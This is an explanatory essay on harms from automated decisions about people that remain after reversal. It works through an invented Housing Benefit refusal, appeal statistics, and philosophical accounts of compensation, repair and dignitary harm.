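# Harms of automated decisions about people that reversal does not repair

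## How automated decisions about people are made and corrected

An automated decision is an outcome about a particular person that software produces, usually by calculating a score or applying a rule and then comparing the result with a cut-off. Banks use such decisions to refuse loans, employers to reject job applicants, and public bodies to stop benefits or set hours of home care. The person the decision concerns is called the decision subject. The software can be simple, such as a council's benefits program that checks a person's savings against a limit. *What is ADM*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that the legal rules on automated decision-making (ADM) can cover systems with no artificial intelligence or complex algorithms.

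France's 1978 data law barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred public bodies and private firms from basing one on such a profile alone (final text in Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés*, 1977). The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea across Europe as a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave's *Minding the machine* (2000) traces that right to the French law and quotes the European Commission's worry that people would lose their influence over institutions that decided only on a person's "data shadow".

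The usual safeguard today is correction. Someone who thinks a decision is wrong complains, and the organisation reviews it. If the complaint is justified, the organisation replaces the wrong decision with the right one, for example by granting a benefit it had refused. This replacement is a reversal. Reversal clearly does a lot of good, but relying on it raises the question of what is still wrong after the decision has been corrected.

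### One refusal, from claim to back payment

Margaret and Alan Hale, aged 74 and 76, are an invented couple who rent a flat in an English town. The sums and dates in their case are also invented, but the rules and time limits are real. They want to claim Housing Benefit, which local councils pay towards the rent of people on low incomes. Most people of working age now have to claim Universal Credit instead.

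On Monday 3 November 2025 Margaret fills in the council's online form. She gives their income, rent and savings. Their only savings are £9,400 in a joint account. The council's program adds a list of bank accounts from an outside supplier. The list has one entry per account holder, so the joint account appears twice, once under Margaret's name and once under Alan's.

The program then applies the rule and adds up everything the couple hold, but it counts their joint account twice and arrives at £18,800. Councils count joint accounts as capital (North Somerset Council lists them along with Premium Bonds and tax refunds), so including the account once would have been normal.

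The program then applies the savings cut-off. Savings of more than £16,000 usually rule a person out, according to Cambridge City Council's *Housing Benefit*, except for older people who receive one part of another benefit, pension credit. The Hales do not receive that part. On Tuesday 11 November, the program compares £18,800 with £16,000 and marks the claim as refused, without anyone at the council having read it.

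The notice goes out the same day and gives the reason (savings above the limit) and the time allowed for a challenge. A council must notify everyone affected by a decision, and they normally have one month from the date on the letter to ask for a reconsideration, according to *Housing benefit reconsiderations and appeals*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter.

At this point the council already holds evidence of an error, because one part of the file records savings of £9,400 and another records £18,800. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes nearly the same situation in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where it says a welfare system should be able to spot records that conflict with what the claimant declared, alert a member of staff and, where necessary, hand the case over. The Hales' council never built that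 step into its system.

On 1 December Margaret asks the council to look at its decision again. She writes that their savings are well under £16,000, but she can't say where the larger figure came from, so she also requests a copy of the data the council holds about her. Citizens Advice's *Challenging a Housing Benefit decision* warns that such a request can take six to eight weeks, longer than the month allowed for a challenge, so it tells people to send the challenge first and the evidence later.

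A different member of staff took the case, as in the procedure that Newcastle City Council's *Appeal a Housing Benefit decision* describes. This officer opened the record, saw a total of £18,800, and confirmed the refusal on 12 January 2026. Human review is a useful term only if it means examination of a case by a person with the authority and the information to change the outcome. The officer's check did not meet that definition, because he had the authority but not the list of accounts behind the total, and he did not look for it.

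Margaret's copy of the data arrives on 19 January. She sees the same account number on two lines and appeals on 26 January. A council that receives an appeal must first reconsider its decision, unless it has already done so. Margaret's council already has, so it passes the case to the First-tier Tribunal, a judicial body independent of the council, on 23 February. This takes four weeks, which an Ombudsman once suggested as the normal limit.

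The tribunal hears the appeal on 9 November 2026, 37 weeks later. The wait matches the average age of the social security and child support cases the tribunal closed between April and June 2026, which was three weeks more than a year before, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Most of those cases are disability claims, so a housing case might well go faster or slower. At a short hearing, the tribunal sees one account, finds savings of £9,400, and rules that the Hales were entitled to benefit from 10 November 2025. The council owes them £6,240 for 52 weeks at £120 a week. It pays this without interest on 30 November, when it also starts the regular payments.

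That is a complete reversal, since the Hales ended up with every pound of benefit that the right decision would have given them. By then they had paid the rent out of their savings and, in June, sold their car.

If Margaret had not acted on the letter, she would have needed special circumstances to appeal late, and after 13 months the tribunal could not have accepted an appeal at all. Shelter notes that a council can revise a decision at any time if the cause was an official error. Margaret could still have asked for that, but only if she knew there was an error.

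### Where a person can stand in the chain

No one at the council looked at the Hales' claim until Margaret complained. The council could have involved a member of staff at either of two earlier stages.

By far the most common arrangement in European migration offices is for software to advise officials, who make the final decision, according to *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024), a legal study of how those offices use software. The programs mostly sort or flag applications. Their advice can still strongly affect what happens to someone. Since 2019, the UK Home Office has used a system to catch sham marriages that sorts couples who plan to marry into green and red groups. Officials decide what to do about a red couple, but the red label sets off the interviews and house visits, or a delay to the wedding of up to seventy days. Officials may also just follow the advice. The European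 Data Protection Supervisor cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. Psychologists call this automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output more than one's own judgment of the evidence.

The council could instead have required an officer to approve the program's proposed outcome before it took effect. In the Hales' case, an officer would have opened the file on 11 November, before the letter went out. The EDPS treats this as the point where oversight can matter most, because the officer can still prevent the harm instead of making up for it. Reviewing every case is expensive, so some agencies automate only approvals. Norway's immigration directorate lets software grant family residence and citizenship applications that clearly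 qualify and gives all the others to a caseworker, Palmiotto reports, and the EU designed its travel authorisation scheme for visa-exempt visitors the same way. Under such a scheme a person considers every refusal, although the caseworker starts with a file that the software has already declined to approve.

Human approval of an automated decision is a useful safeguard only if the reviewer can reject the decision. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for staff to have a job description that explicitly allows them to override the system, a maximum workload per shift, a plain-language account of the reasons for each decision, and protection from reprisals if they halt the system. For decisions with legal effects, it calls for more than one person to check independently. It also suggests occasionally inserting deliberate errors to test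 whether reviewers catch them. An officer with forty refusals to approve in a morning and no list of accounts to check would probably have approved the Hales' refusal too.

The Hales got a review after a complaint. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, calls this "human intervention", a review that the decision subject can request afterwards, and distinguishes it from "human involvement", a person's part in making the decision. The distinction matters legally because UK law treats a decision as solely automated when it has legal or similarly significant effects and no human was meaningfully involved, as the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) sets out. A review in December does not change how the decision was made in November. Review on request also covers only the people who ask for it, and the refusal is already in force by the time they get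 it.

### The ordinary routes of correction

Benefits have the most developed route for correcting decisions. Much as in the Hales' case, people challenging a central government benefits decision first go through an internal review, called a mandatory reconsideration, and then go to the tribunal. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), an answer by the minister Sir Stephen Timms in December 2026, gives the median wait for the review as 53 days for Universal Credit, 72 days for children's disability allowance, and 33 days for pensions and other retirement benefits. The tribunal decided roughly 20,000 benefit and child support cases at a hearing between April and June 2026, and 60% went the claimant's way, from 45% for Universal Credit to 67% for the main disability benefit. These success rates cover only people who kept going through both stages, so they are weak evidence of how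 many first decisions are wrong. Claimants who win receive back payments.

Complaints about how the council behaved, rather than about the amount, have to go to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. Shelter describes a 2007 case in which Northampton's council went to court for possession of a woman's home and sent bailiffs to collect her council tax while her benefit claim was still unresolved. The Ombudsman had the council apologise, write off what it said she owed, and pay her compensation.

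A person refused credit normally disputes the record rather than the refusal. The lender often relies on data or a score from a separate company (SCHUFA is the best-known one in Germany), so the applicant asks that company to correct its file and then applies for the loan again. The French law of 1978 already contained the main parts of this process. People could demand the correction of inaccurate, incomplete or outdated information about themselves. The record-keeper normally had to prove that a disputed entry was right, and had to pass any correction on to third parties who had received the old version. The articles that set out these rules did not require a bank that had acted on the old version to reconsider its decision.

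Disputing the record also helps only people whose record is wrong. The Hales' case had a right answer because their savings were either above £16,000 or below it, but a credit score is an estimate. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 5%, and a hundred applicants are each estimated at 8%. If the estimate is accurate, about 92 of them would have repaid. The lender refuses all hundred, even though their files may contain no errors to dispute. Nobody will learn which applicants would have repaid, because none of them got the loan.

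To set a person's hours of care, a nurse or social worker records what the person can and cannot do, and software converts the answers into hours. Someone who thinks the hours are too few can ask for a new assessment or appeal. If the new assessment gives more hours, the extra hours normally start from that point. A council can pay months of past rent in one sum, but it cannot go back and provide the help someone needed in those months, such as help getting out of bed.

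Job applicants usually have no way to get an automated rejection corrected. An employer that screens by software sends a short rejection or nothing. UK law gives candidates safeguards against solely automated decisions. However, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that when the ICO looked at recruitment, it concluded that employers would need "a greater range of safeguards" than its evidence suggested they had. Part of the difficulty is that a rejection takes away nothing the applicant had before. Bygrave argued in 2000 that a decision can affect people significantly even if it leaves their position unchanged, giving the example of a psychological test after which no candidate gets an offer. Reversing a rejection would mean giving the candidate the job, and by then the employer has usually given it to somebody else.

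## What it means for an injury to survive correction

The council's payment of £6,240 completed the reversal, but by then the Hales had sold their car and spent a year worrying about the rent. Whether they still have a complaint depends on what a correction should achieve.

A reversal corrects only the decision. Compensation is money or another good that makes up for what the person lost before the reversal, and the Hales received none. At 4% a year, the interest on their late payments comes to about £140. If their car sold for £2,000 and a similar one now costs £2,800, the council would owe them about £940 on top of the back payment, not counting any compensation for the worry.

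Repair is more demanding, because it leaves the person with no complaint about the decision or how the organisation made it. If the council paid Margaret the £940 and something for the worry, she could still object that nobody there read her claim before refusing it. An organisation can therefore reverse a decision without compensating the person, or compensate them without repairing the injury. It can also compensate them without reversing the decision, as when an employer pays a wrongly rejected applicant after giving the job to somebody else. A residual injury is anything the person still has to complain of after a reversal.

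"No remaining complaint" has to mean no remaining grounds for complaint, because many people who get a wrong decision never complain, even when the harm remains.

### Reversible and reversed

A hypothetical agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a year and wrongly refuses 4,000 people. One in ten of them appeals, and 80% of those 400 appeals succeed. The agency reverses 320 wrongful refusals, and the other 3,680 stand.

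The agency has the power, money and procedure to reverse all 4,000 wrong refusals, but it reverses 8% of them. If each refusal costs the person £6,240 a year, as it did the Hales, the agency pays back about £2 million and keeps about £23 million that it owes. Its managers are unlikely to notice, because an error that nobody appeals looks just like a correct refusal in the records. They see a few hundred appeals and a tribunal that usually corrects the mistake.

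Better appeals would not help much. If all 400 appeals succeeded, 3,600 wrongful refusals would still stand. If twice as many people appealed and the success rate stayed the same, 3,360 would stand. Halving the number of initial errors would leave 1,840 after appeals.

The proportions resemble those of a real system. Many older Americans get their health insurance through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the public coverage and often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient has it. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the US health policy research group KFF, insurers issued 4.1 million denials that year. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of them, but 80.7% of the appeals overturned the denial. Roughly 380,000 denials were therefore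 reversed, and 3.7 million were left standing.

As with the British tribunals, the success rate of appeals is weak evidence of how many unappealed denials were wrong. The American figures also don't separate denials by software from denials by staff. Appeals succeed less often elsewhere. For 2025, MedCity News (2026) reports success rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and 43% for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Appeals were rare that year too, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*.

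An appeal also has to reach somebody who can find the mistake. *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from FIGI, an international programme on access to financial services, notes that a request for reconsideration is of little use if it only triggers another automated decision, which the person would then have to contest. FIGI also expects that people will mostly be able to contest bad data or missing consent, and seldom the reasoning built into the software.

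### Full compensation, and a case where it is nothing

Robert Nozick wrote that a payment fully compensates a person for an act if she is no worse off with both than she would have been with neither (*Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, 1974, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Black Reparations*). He measured this by the person's own preferences, so the £940 would not fully compensate Margaret if she would still rather have had the benefit on time. If it would take £2,500 for her not to mind whether the benefit came late or on time, then £2,500 is full compensation. Alan might need more or less.

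Enough money may well repair the loss of the rent, the car and perhaps the worry, but it does not repair injuries in which the person loses nothing. Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) argues against John Stuart Mill's view that the state may restrict only conduct that harms others. Ripstein's best-known example, as James Edwards's *Harm Principles* retells it, is a man who enters a stranger's home without permission, naps in the bed and leaves. He damages nothing and nobody ever finds out.

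A man sleeps in a woman's bed without her permission and leaves her exactly as well off as if he had stayed away. Under Nozick's condition, she is fully compensated without any payment. But he wronged her, because she has the right to decide who sleeps in her bed. If full compensation amounted to repair, she would have had no complaint in the first place.

Ripstein concludes that liberals should give up the harm principle and instead protect each person's sovereignty over their own affairs. Edwards disagrees and defends a version of the principle on which the state may ban harmless trespass because the ban prevents other, harmful trespasses. But he accepts that the napping man wrongs the owner, so the dispute over criminal law doesn't undermine the example. Victor Tadros (2011) thinks that a sound theory of criminal law needs the ideas of both harm and interference with sovereignty.

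The common law long ago separated a wrong from the damage it causes. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 North Carolina case in the legal collection *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man entered another's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, claiming it as his own, but marked no trees and cut no bushes. The trial judge told the jury that this was no trespass. The appeal court disagreed, holding that every unauthorised entry is a trespass and that the damage done affects only how much the owner can recover.

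Ripstein's explanation does not apply directly to automated decisions. A council that decides a benefit claim isn't intruding on anyone, since the claimant asked it to decide. If its decision wrongs a person who loses nothing by it, the council must have breached some other duty, such as a duty to consider her case or to hear her first, and that duty needs its own argument.

A payment that the council chooses to make afterwards is different from one that Margaret agrees to beforehand. She would probably be happy to let a program refuse her for £50,000, but she would then have sold her right to a proper decision, and nobody would have wronged her. Nozick did not think that people may do as they like to others as long as they fully compensate them later. One of his reasons was that the person who acts would then keep the whole gain, which the two would have shared if they had bargained.

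Another objection is that if a person has lost nothing, their complaint is not about a harm. This is correct on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account, which Edwards discusses. Raz holds that something harms a person only if it diminishes their prospects in life by taking away valuable opportunities or the ability to use them. On this account, a painful visit to the dentist usually does no harm, and being frisked at an airport is usually "a harmless indignity". The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg used a wider notion, on which a setback to a person's interests is enough, so a trespass that the owner never notices can be a harm.

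Choosing between these accounts mostly settles what to call the complaint. The customary names are "dignitary harm" and "procedural harm", but on Raz's account some of what they cover is wrong without being harmful. Using "harm" for every wrong would not help, because calling something a harm would then add nothing to calling it a wrong. Indignities can also turn into harms in Raz's sense. Offensive jokes can drive someone to withdraw from workplace life, and an applicant rejected for the tenth time without anyone reading her application may stop applying.

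The objection is stronger as a point about priorities. A council that can afford only one improvement has good reason to pay people sooner rather than address an injury that leaves nobody worse off.

### Next best

John Gardner's *What is Tort Law For?* (2011) uses an example from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick to explain why somebody who has broken a duty should have to make up for it. A father promises to take his children to the beach today, but one of his students gets into serious trouble and he spends the day helping instead. He now has to take the children tomorrow, or on the next suitable day, although he never promised them that.

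He can no longer keep the promise, not even partly, because it was a promise about today. But some of the reasons behind it still apply. He had reason to spare the children disappointment, and he can still limit it, for example by taking them to the ice rink if there is no sunny day soon. Gardner's continuity thesis holds that the duty to make up for a wrong rests on the same reasons as the duty that the person broke, and that it requires the next best way of satisfying them. In a later book, which Haris Psarras quotes, Gardner describes the remedy as whatever conformity with the original reasons is still possible.

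This helps explain why some corrections work better than others. A council owes Housing Benefit every week so that tenants can pay their rent without spending their savings. A lump sum a year later serves that purpose fairly well if the tenant had savings to spend, but badly if she lost the flat. Extra hours of care in October do almost nothing for a disabled man who went without the help he needed to get out of bed in March.

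Gardner thinks that breaking a duty and then correcting the breach is never equivalent to performing the duty. He therefore rejects the idea, which he traces to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, that breaking a contract and paying damages is as good as keeping it. He also thinks that courts cannot make up the difference with an extra award: "The gap cannot be filled." He uses "the remainder" to mean the reasons that nobody can satisfy any more. They can no longer guide action, but they are still reasons for regret.

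Gardner credits much of this to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that when two moral claims conflict, the one that rightly gives way does not disappear, so the person who overrode it has something to regret even if they chose correctly. Allyn Fives (2024) objects that Williams still has to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. Gardner's explanation is that the reason remains because nobody satisfied it, and that regret can be rational without being useful. Readers who side with Fives may feel that this restates the point more than it proves it.

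Whether Williams or Fives is right hardly matters for the Hales, since nothing outweighed the council's duty to pay them. It matters more when a council automates its decisions for a good reason, such as cutting a six-month backlog, and can argue that paying people on time outweighed reading each claim individually. If Williams is right, the claimant whom nobody considered may still be owed some acknowledgement, even though automating was the correct choice, whereas on Fives's view it would take a further argument to show this.

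It is also unclear who can offer the acknowledgement. David Sussman (2014) describes remorse as an appreciation of one's own wrongdoing that moves a person to make reparation, and bystanders cannot make amends for what somebody else did. The tribunal gave the Hales the right decision, but it had never wronged them, so an apology from it would have been odd. The apology would have to come from the council, but no individual there had made the November decision.

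Critics of Gardner's thesis, including the American tort scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, argue that it gives too little weight to the wrong itself when it explains why the wrongdoer owes anything. John Oberdiek's *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* (2023) defends the thesis against them. If the critics are right, making good a loss is an even poorer guide to whether the injury has been repaired, because the wrongdoer must also answer for having done wrong.

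This argument may seem too broad. Nobody can change the past, so on Gardner's view every act leaves some remainder and would therefore be irreparable. A bank that takes £20 by mistake and returns it within the hour would be in the same position as a council that caused someone to lose her home.

Gardner can reply by distinguishing two kinds of transaction. Some become wrongs only if nobody corrects them. The bank's mistake is plausibly one of these, because returning the £20 promptly leaves the customer with nothing worth complaining about. Other acts are wrong even if the person responsible corrects them promptly and conscientiously, because too much remains that no correction can reach. The past cannot be changed in either case, but only the second kind leaves a residual injury. With automated decisions, the difficulty is telling which kind one is dealing with. A loan refused and then granted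 five minutes later, for example, looks like the bank's mistake.

### The instant-reversal test

Residual injuries come in three kinds. The most familiar is loss that builds up before the reversal. Some of it accrues steadily, like the Hales' £120 a week, and some cascades as one loss leads somebody else to impose another. For example, a tenant falls into arrears, the landlord goes to court, the judgment appears on her credit file, and a lender turns her down. The other two kinds, dignitary and procedural harm, can occur whatever the outcome. Dignitary harm is being treated as less than a person owed consideration, and procedural harm is being denied notice, reasons, a hearing or an impartial decision-maker. FIGI traces the right to contest an automated decision to both due process and respect for a person's dignity.

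People usually complain of several of these at once. One way to separate them is to suppose that the organisation reverses the decision the instant it takes effect and fully compensates the person, in Nozick's sense, for anything already lost. Any complaint that would remain is dignitary or procedural, and the rest are about losses.

A procedural complaint, unlike a dignitary one, would disappear if the person had also had notice, reasons and a fair hearing beforehand. Suppose a lender scores people by neighbourhood and refuses a man because of where he lives. He gets a full explanation and a fair hearing, and the lender immediately grants him the loan. If he still objects that the score took no account of anything he had done, his complaint is dignitary.

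If the Hales' refusal of 11 November had been reversed instantly, they would have kept the car, the savings and a quiet year. Their remaining complaint would be that the program refused them before anyone asked about the £18,800, which a phone call would have explained. That complaint is small and procedural, and some people in their place would say, perhaps rightly, that no injury remained.

The test covers one decision at a time, so the officer's review of 12 January must be tested separately. If the council had reversed his confirmation as soon as he made it and paid for the losses to that date, Margaret could still complain that she had asked for a person to look at her case and he had copied the total from the screen. That complaint is more serious than the one from November, although a person made the decision.

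A loss can also be impossible to make up for with money without being dignitary. Perhaps no sum would leave the disabled man as well off, in his own view, as if he had been able to get up in March. But his complaint is still about a loss that built up over time, because an instant reversal would have put a carer in his room the next morning.

The test also does not show that a complaint is justified. People resent decisions that were correct, courteous and properly explained, and that resentment too would remain even if we imagined the decision reversed. Whether a person has a real grievance when nobody considered her as an individual depends on what the organisation making the decision owes her.

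## Dignitary harm: being judged without being considered as a person

Ray, the man the lender refused because of his neighbourhood, has since received an explanation, a hearing and the loan. Philosophers disagree about what else the lender owed him, and therefore about what his injury is.

### What the injury might be

Immanuel Kant thought that we may use other people for our purposes, as anyone who hires a plumber does, but may never treat them as if their only value were their usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) contrasts this with Thomas Hobbes's view that a man's worth is his price, or what somebody would give for the use of his power. Kant held that a person has dignity, a worth that nothing can replace and nobody can lose. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) applies this idea of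 dignity to software. Human officials also handle people as numbers, but a fully automated system usually takes in no further information about the person and judges them by values calculated from data about many others. On this account, the lender harmed Ray by treating him as a thing with measurements.

The account fits a refusal awkwardly, because a lender that turns Ray away isn't using him for anything. It works better as a complaint about standing, the ability to make claims on others that distinguishes a person from a thing. The Prindle Institute (2026), an American ethics centre, draws on John Rawls's idea that free people are "self-authenticating" sources of claims, meaning that their claims count because they make them. An institution that predicts what people will do, instead of justifying its decisions to them, may fail to treat them as free. But this makes the complaint more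 about being given reasons and a hearing, and Ray has had both.

In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is thinking well of someone's character, and people have to earn it. Recognition respect for people means giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that they are people. A lender can refuse a loan to a man it believes to be a rogue and still show him recognition respect. On this account, the injury comes from how the lender decided, if nobody gave weight to the fact that a person would have to live with the result. Software doesn't deliberate as people do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rules, systems and institutions can also express disrespect, so Ray can direct his complaint at the organisation that set the software up.

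The philosopher Christine Susienka builds on Darwall in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). She thinks that when a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that would save a patient, a human must understand what the decision means for that person's life and take it on as their own. In her view AI cannot do this, so leaving such decisions to it denies people recognition respect, even if it always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. Giving everyone the same AI judge would treat them equally but still deny them this respect. Her argument relies on existing duties, such as a doctor's to a patient, so it applies less strongly to Ray, whose lender had no such relationship with him, than to a defendant.

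In *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* (2014), which is about racial segregation, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that the wrong lies in what a treatment expresses. An action demeans people, she argues, if it expresses that they are less worthy of equal concern or respect and whoever does it has the power to put them down. What an action expresses depends on its context. Seating teenagers at the back of a school bus demeans nobody, but making black passengers sit at the back of buses in Montgomery, Alabama, demeaned them. Software that scores every applicant expresses little about Ray in particular. But if the lender had a banker phone applicants from rich districts and left Ray's district to the software, this would express that people in his district weren't worth a banker's time, even if the scores were accurate.

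On a plainer account, whether someone is treated as an individual depends on what information the decision-maker used. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that we treat someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us, statistical or not, in deciding how to treat them. Benjamin Eidelson's version emphasizes evidence of how a person has used her autonomy to shape her life. Suppose Ray has paid his rent on time for six years, and the lender could have seen the record for a few pounds but looked only at his postcode. On either version, the lender failed to treat him as an individual.

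### The right to be an exception

Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, turn this last idea into something a bank or a court could apply. They define a data-driven rule as one derived from past records, such as a score that predicts repayment. These rules work well on average, so there will always be people they don't fit, through no fault of their own. Nobody can list these exceptions beforehand, because anyone who could would correct the rule. People can be exceptions because their group has little data, but also because the rule is too simple for the pattern it has to capture, the world has changed since the records were collected, or the records leave out a fact that matters.

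Cen and Raghavan argue that people have a right to be an exception. In their view, a decision-maker may not presume that its rule fits the person it is deciding about. Before imposing a harm, it must take due care to rule out that the person is an exception, and the greater the harm, the more care it must take.

How carefully a decision must be checked therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong refusal would do someone very little harm, a cursory check is enough. For a measure of harm, Cen and Raghavan point to existing legal standards, such as "significant effects" in EU data protection law, rather than proposing their own.

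Individualisation is how much relevant information about a person a rule uses. A lending rule that uses age, address and occupation is more individualised than one that uses only age and address. But adding information can reduce the evidence behind a prediction. Suppose a medical program makes predictions by finding similar past patients. If its designers add each patient's height and weight in every year of life, the program will have hardly any similar patients to draw on.

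Some uncertainty remains however much information a decision rule uses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information and shrinks as that information arrives, but aleatoric uncertainty remains because the information does not exist anywhere when the decision is made. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official who must decide at a child's birth whether to confine the child for life, based on a prediction of whether the child will ever commit murder. Even if the official knew everything there is to know about the newborn, locking the child up would still be wrong.

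Ray's loan shows how the elements combine. Suppose he has an estimated 8% chance of default. The lender earns £500 on a £10,000 loan that is repaid and loses £9,500 on one that isn't, so it breaks even at a 5% chance of default. It would lose an average of £300 per loan on applicants like Ray, which is a good business reason to refuse. But there is a 92% chance that Ray would have repaid. If he wants the money for a newer car, a quick check is probably enough. If he will lose his home without it, the lender should look at his rent record before refusing him, and if the doubt is still large, it should lean towards the outcome that does less harm.

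The lender would not have to accept unlimited losses. Cen and Raghavan sketch a complaints procedure modelled on American employment discrimination law. Ray would have to show that the lender had neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The lender could answer that doing better would take significant resources or harm others disproportionately. Ray could then win by proposing a better method that avoids these problems. Cen and Raghavan leave open how much confidence is enough.

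A decision-maker can violate the right to be considered as a person without making a mistake. When a court refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have turned up for trial, so he can't prove an error, but he can show that nobody asked whether the risk score suited his case. A judge who sentenced people by flipping a coin would wrong even the defendants who got the right sentence. A careful decision can also turn out wrong without violating this right. Reversal corrects mistaken outcomes, so it doesn't repair the failure to consider someone as a person.

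### The argument and its premises

The claim that a dignitary injury outlasts a reversal rests on three premises:

1. An organisation that makes a weighty decision about a person owes her consideration as an individual.
2. The system it used gave her none.
3. A later correct outcome does not supply it.

If all three are true, she still has something to complain of after the reversal.

American death penalty law supports a duty to consider people individually. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled out mandatory death sentences because a court must first consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. In 2012 it extended the requirement of individual sentencing to juveniles facing life without parole. The Court required this consideration even though some of these defendants would get the same sentence either way. But these are the gravest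 penalties a state imposes. Landlords may ban all pets, and hardly anyone thinks this injures a tenant whose cat would do no damage. So a duty of individual consideration is plausible for weighty decisions, but it does not hold for decisions in general.

Whether people receive any consideration has to be checked for each system. The Hales received none from the program that refused them, but they might have if the council had built it to pass conflicting figures to an officer with the list of accounts.

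The last premise holds only for some reversals. If Ray's lender fixes its formula and reruns every application overnight, he gets his loan from the same process that refused him, and still nobody has considered him. A tribunal that spends twenty minutes on a claimant's case before reversing the decision does consider her. That consideration comes late, and on Gardner's view it is only the next best thing to what the council owed her, but Ray gets none from the overnight correction.

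### Five hard cases

If the Hales had really held £18,800, the program would have refused them correctly without anyone at the council looking at their case. Apart from pension credit, nothing else about them affects the result. The rule makes no prediction, so they can't be exceptions to it in Cen and Raghavan's sense. They may think the limit is too low, but that is an objection to the law. Susienka's account would still count the refusal as a wrong if losing the rent money were serious enough, which seems a demanding standard for a comparison between two numbers.

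A refusal based on a prediction is harder to defend, even when the prediction is correct. Suppose Ray would have defaulted. The lender was right about him, but on the same evidence it would also have refused the 92 people in his group of 100 who would have repaid. If it owed them a closer look, it owed him one too, even though people would sympathize with him less.

A bored clerk who looked up the figure in a printed table and stamped the form without thinking about the case would have failed the Hales in the same way as the council's program, even though he could have noticed that the two savings figures conflicted. The officer who confirmed their refusal in January came close to doing this. So the injury isn't peculiar to machines. A council that replaces such a clerk with software takes very little from claimants, perhaps only the chance that he would pay attention on a better day.

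A lottery selects people without considering facts about them. If a council has 100 nursery places for 300 children with equal claims and draws lots, the parents who lose are disappointed, but they can't complain that the council failed to consider their child, because no fact about the child affected the result. Losing also implies nothing about the child, whereas Ray's score implies that he is a worse risk than most, largely because of what other people did. Sentencing by coin toss, by contrast, is wrong because what a defendant deserves depends heavily on what he did.

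Identifying people by number does not by itself wrong them. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, the philosopher Erin Beeghly (2018) points out that delis hand out numbered tickets to keep the queue fair, and that she grades her own students as "Student 61" or "Student 4" for the same reason. She compares these examples with the case of Miné Okubo, whose family became No. 13660 when the US government interned Japanese Americans in 1942. All three involve numbers, so the wrong done to Okubo must come from something else.

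Palmiotto reported that Norway's software grants clear-cut citizenship applications without a caseworker. If a lack of consideration always injured people, Norway would be wronging everyone it approves this way, even though they quickly get what they asked for. Cen and Raghavan avoid this result because the right they propose applies only when a decision imposes a harm, so people can't demand consideration in every decision. A few approvals do seem inadequate without it. A refugee who gets protection because of her nationality, without anyone listening to what happened to her, may also have wanted somebody to believe her. People seldom want that when they apply for a loan or a rent payment. Since a reversal is also a favourable decision, Ray isn't wronged a second time when software carries it out.

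In the remaining case, a woman applies for a job and receives a letter saying that the firm turned her down "after careful consideration". She assumes that a manager read her application, but software ranked it too low for anyone to open. She feels no insult, but like the owner of the bed in Ripstein's example, she can be wronged without knowing it. Accounts that look at how the firm decided can explain this wrong. Hellman's account explains it less well. She thinks that an action has an objective social meaning, whatever any particular person takes it to be, but a ranking that nobody outside the firm knows about has hardly any social meaning until someone finds out, whereas everyone in Montgomery could see the segregated buses. The letter is also a lie, which is a separate wrong.

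These cases leave a narrower duty than the one in the first premise. An organisation that seriously burdens someone by applying a rule that may not fit her should check whether the rule fits. It should use the facts relevant to the decision and check more carefully when the harm is greater. Failing to check wrongs her even if the refusal was correct and she never learns how it was decided. Hellman's account still covers arrangements that openly give some people less attention than others. The complaint of being treated as a data point fails on its own. Susienka's account may hold for judges and doctors, if she is right that software cannot do what she asks of them.

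### Everybody generalises

The narrower duty still faces the objection that human decisions rest on generalisations too. *Differences That Make a Difference* treats profiling as a universal feature of human thinking, whether people do it by intuition or with an algorithm. Evidence about Ray's future always depends partly on how other people behaved, so a loan officer who trusts him because of his rent record is also generalising from other tenants who paid their rent and then repaid their loans.

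The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Beeghly quotes, doubts that relying on statistically sound generalisations that have exceptions can even plausibly be called wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't think such reliance is wrong in itself either. Beeghly gives the example of a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket and asks someone in uniform for help. The child has judged a stranger by apparent group membership and has done nothing wrong.

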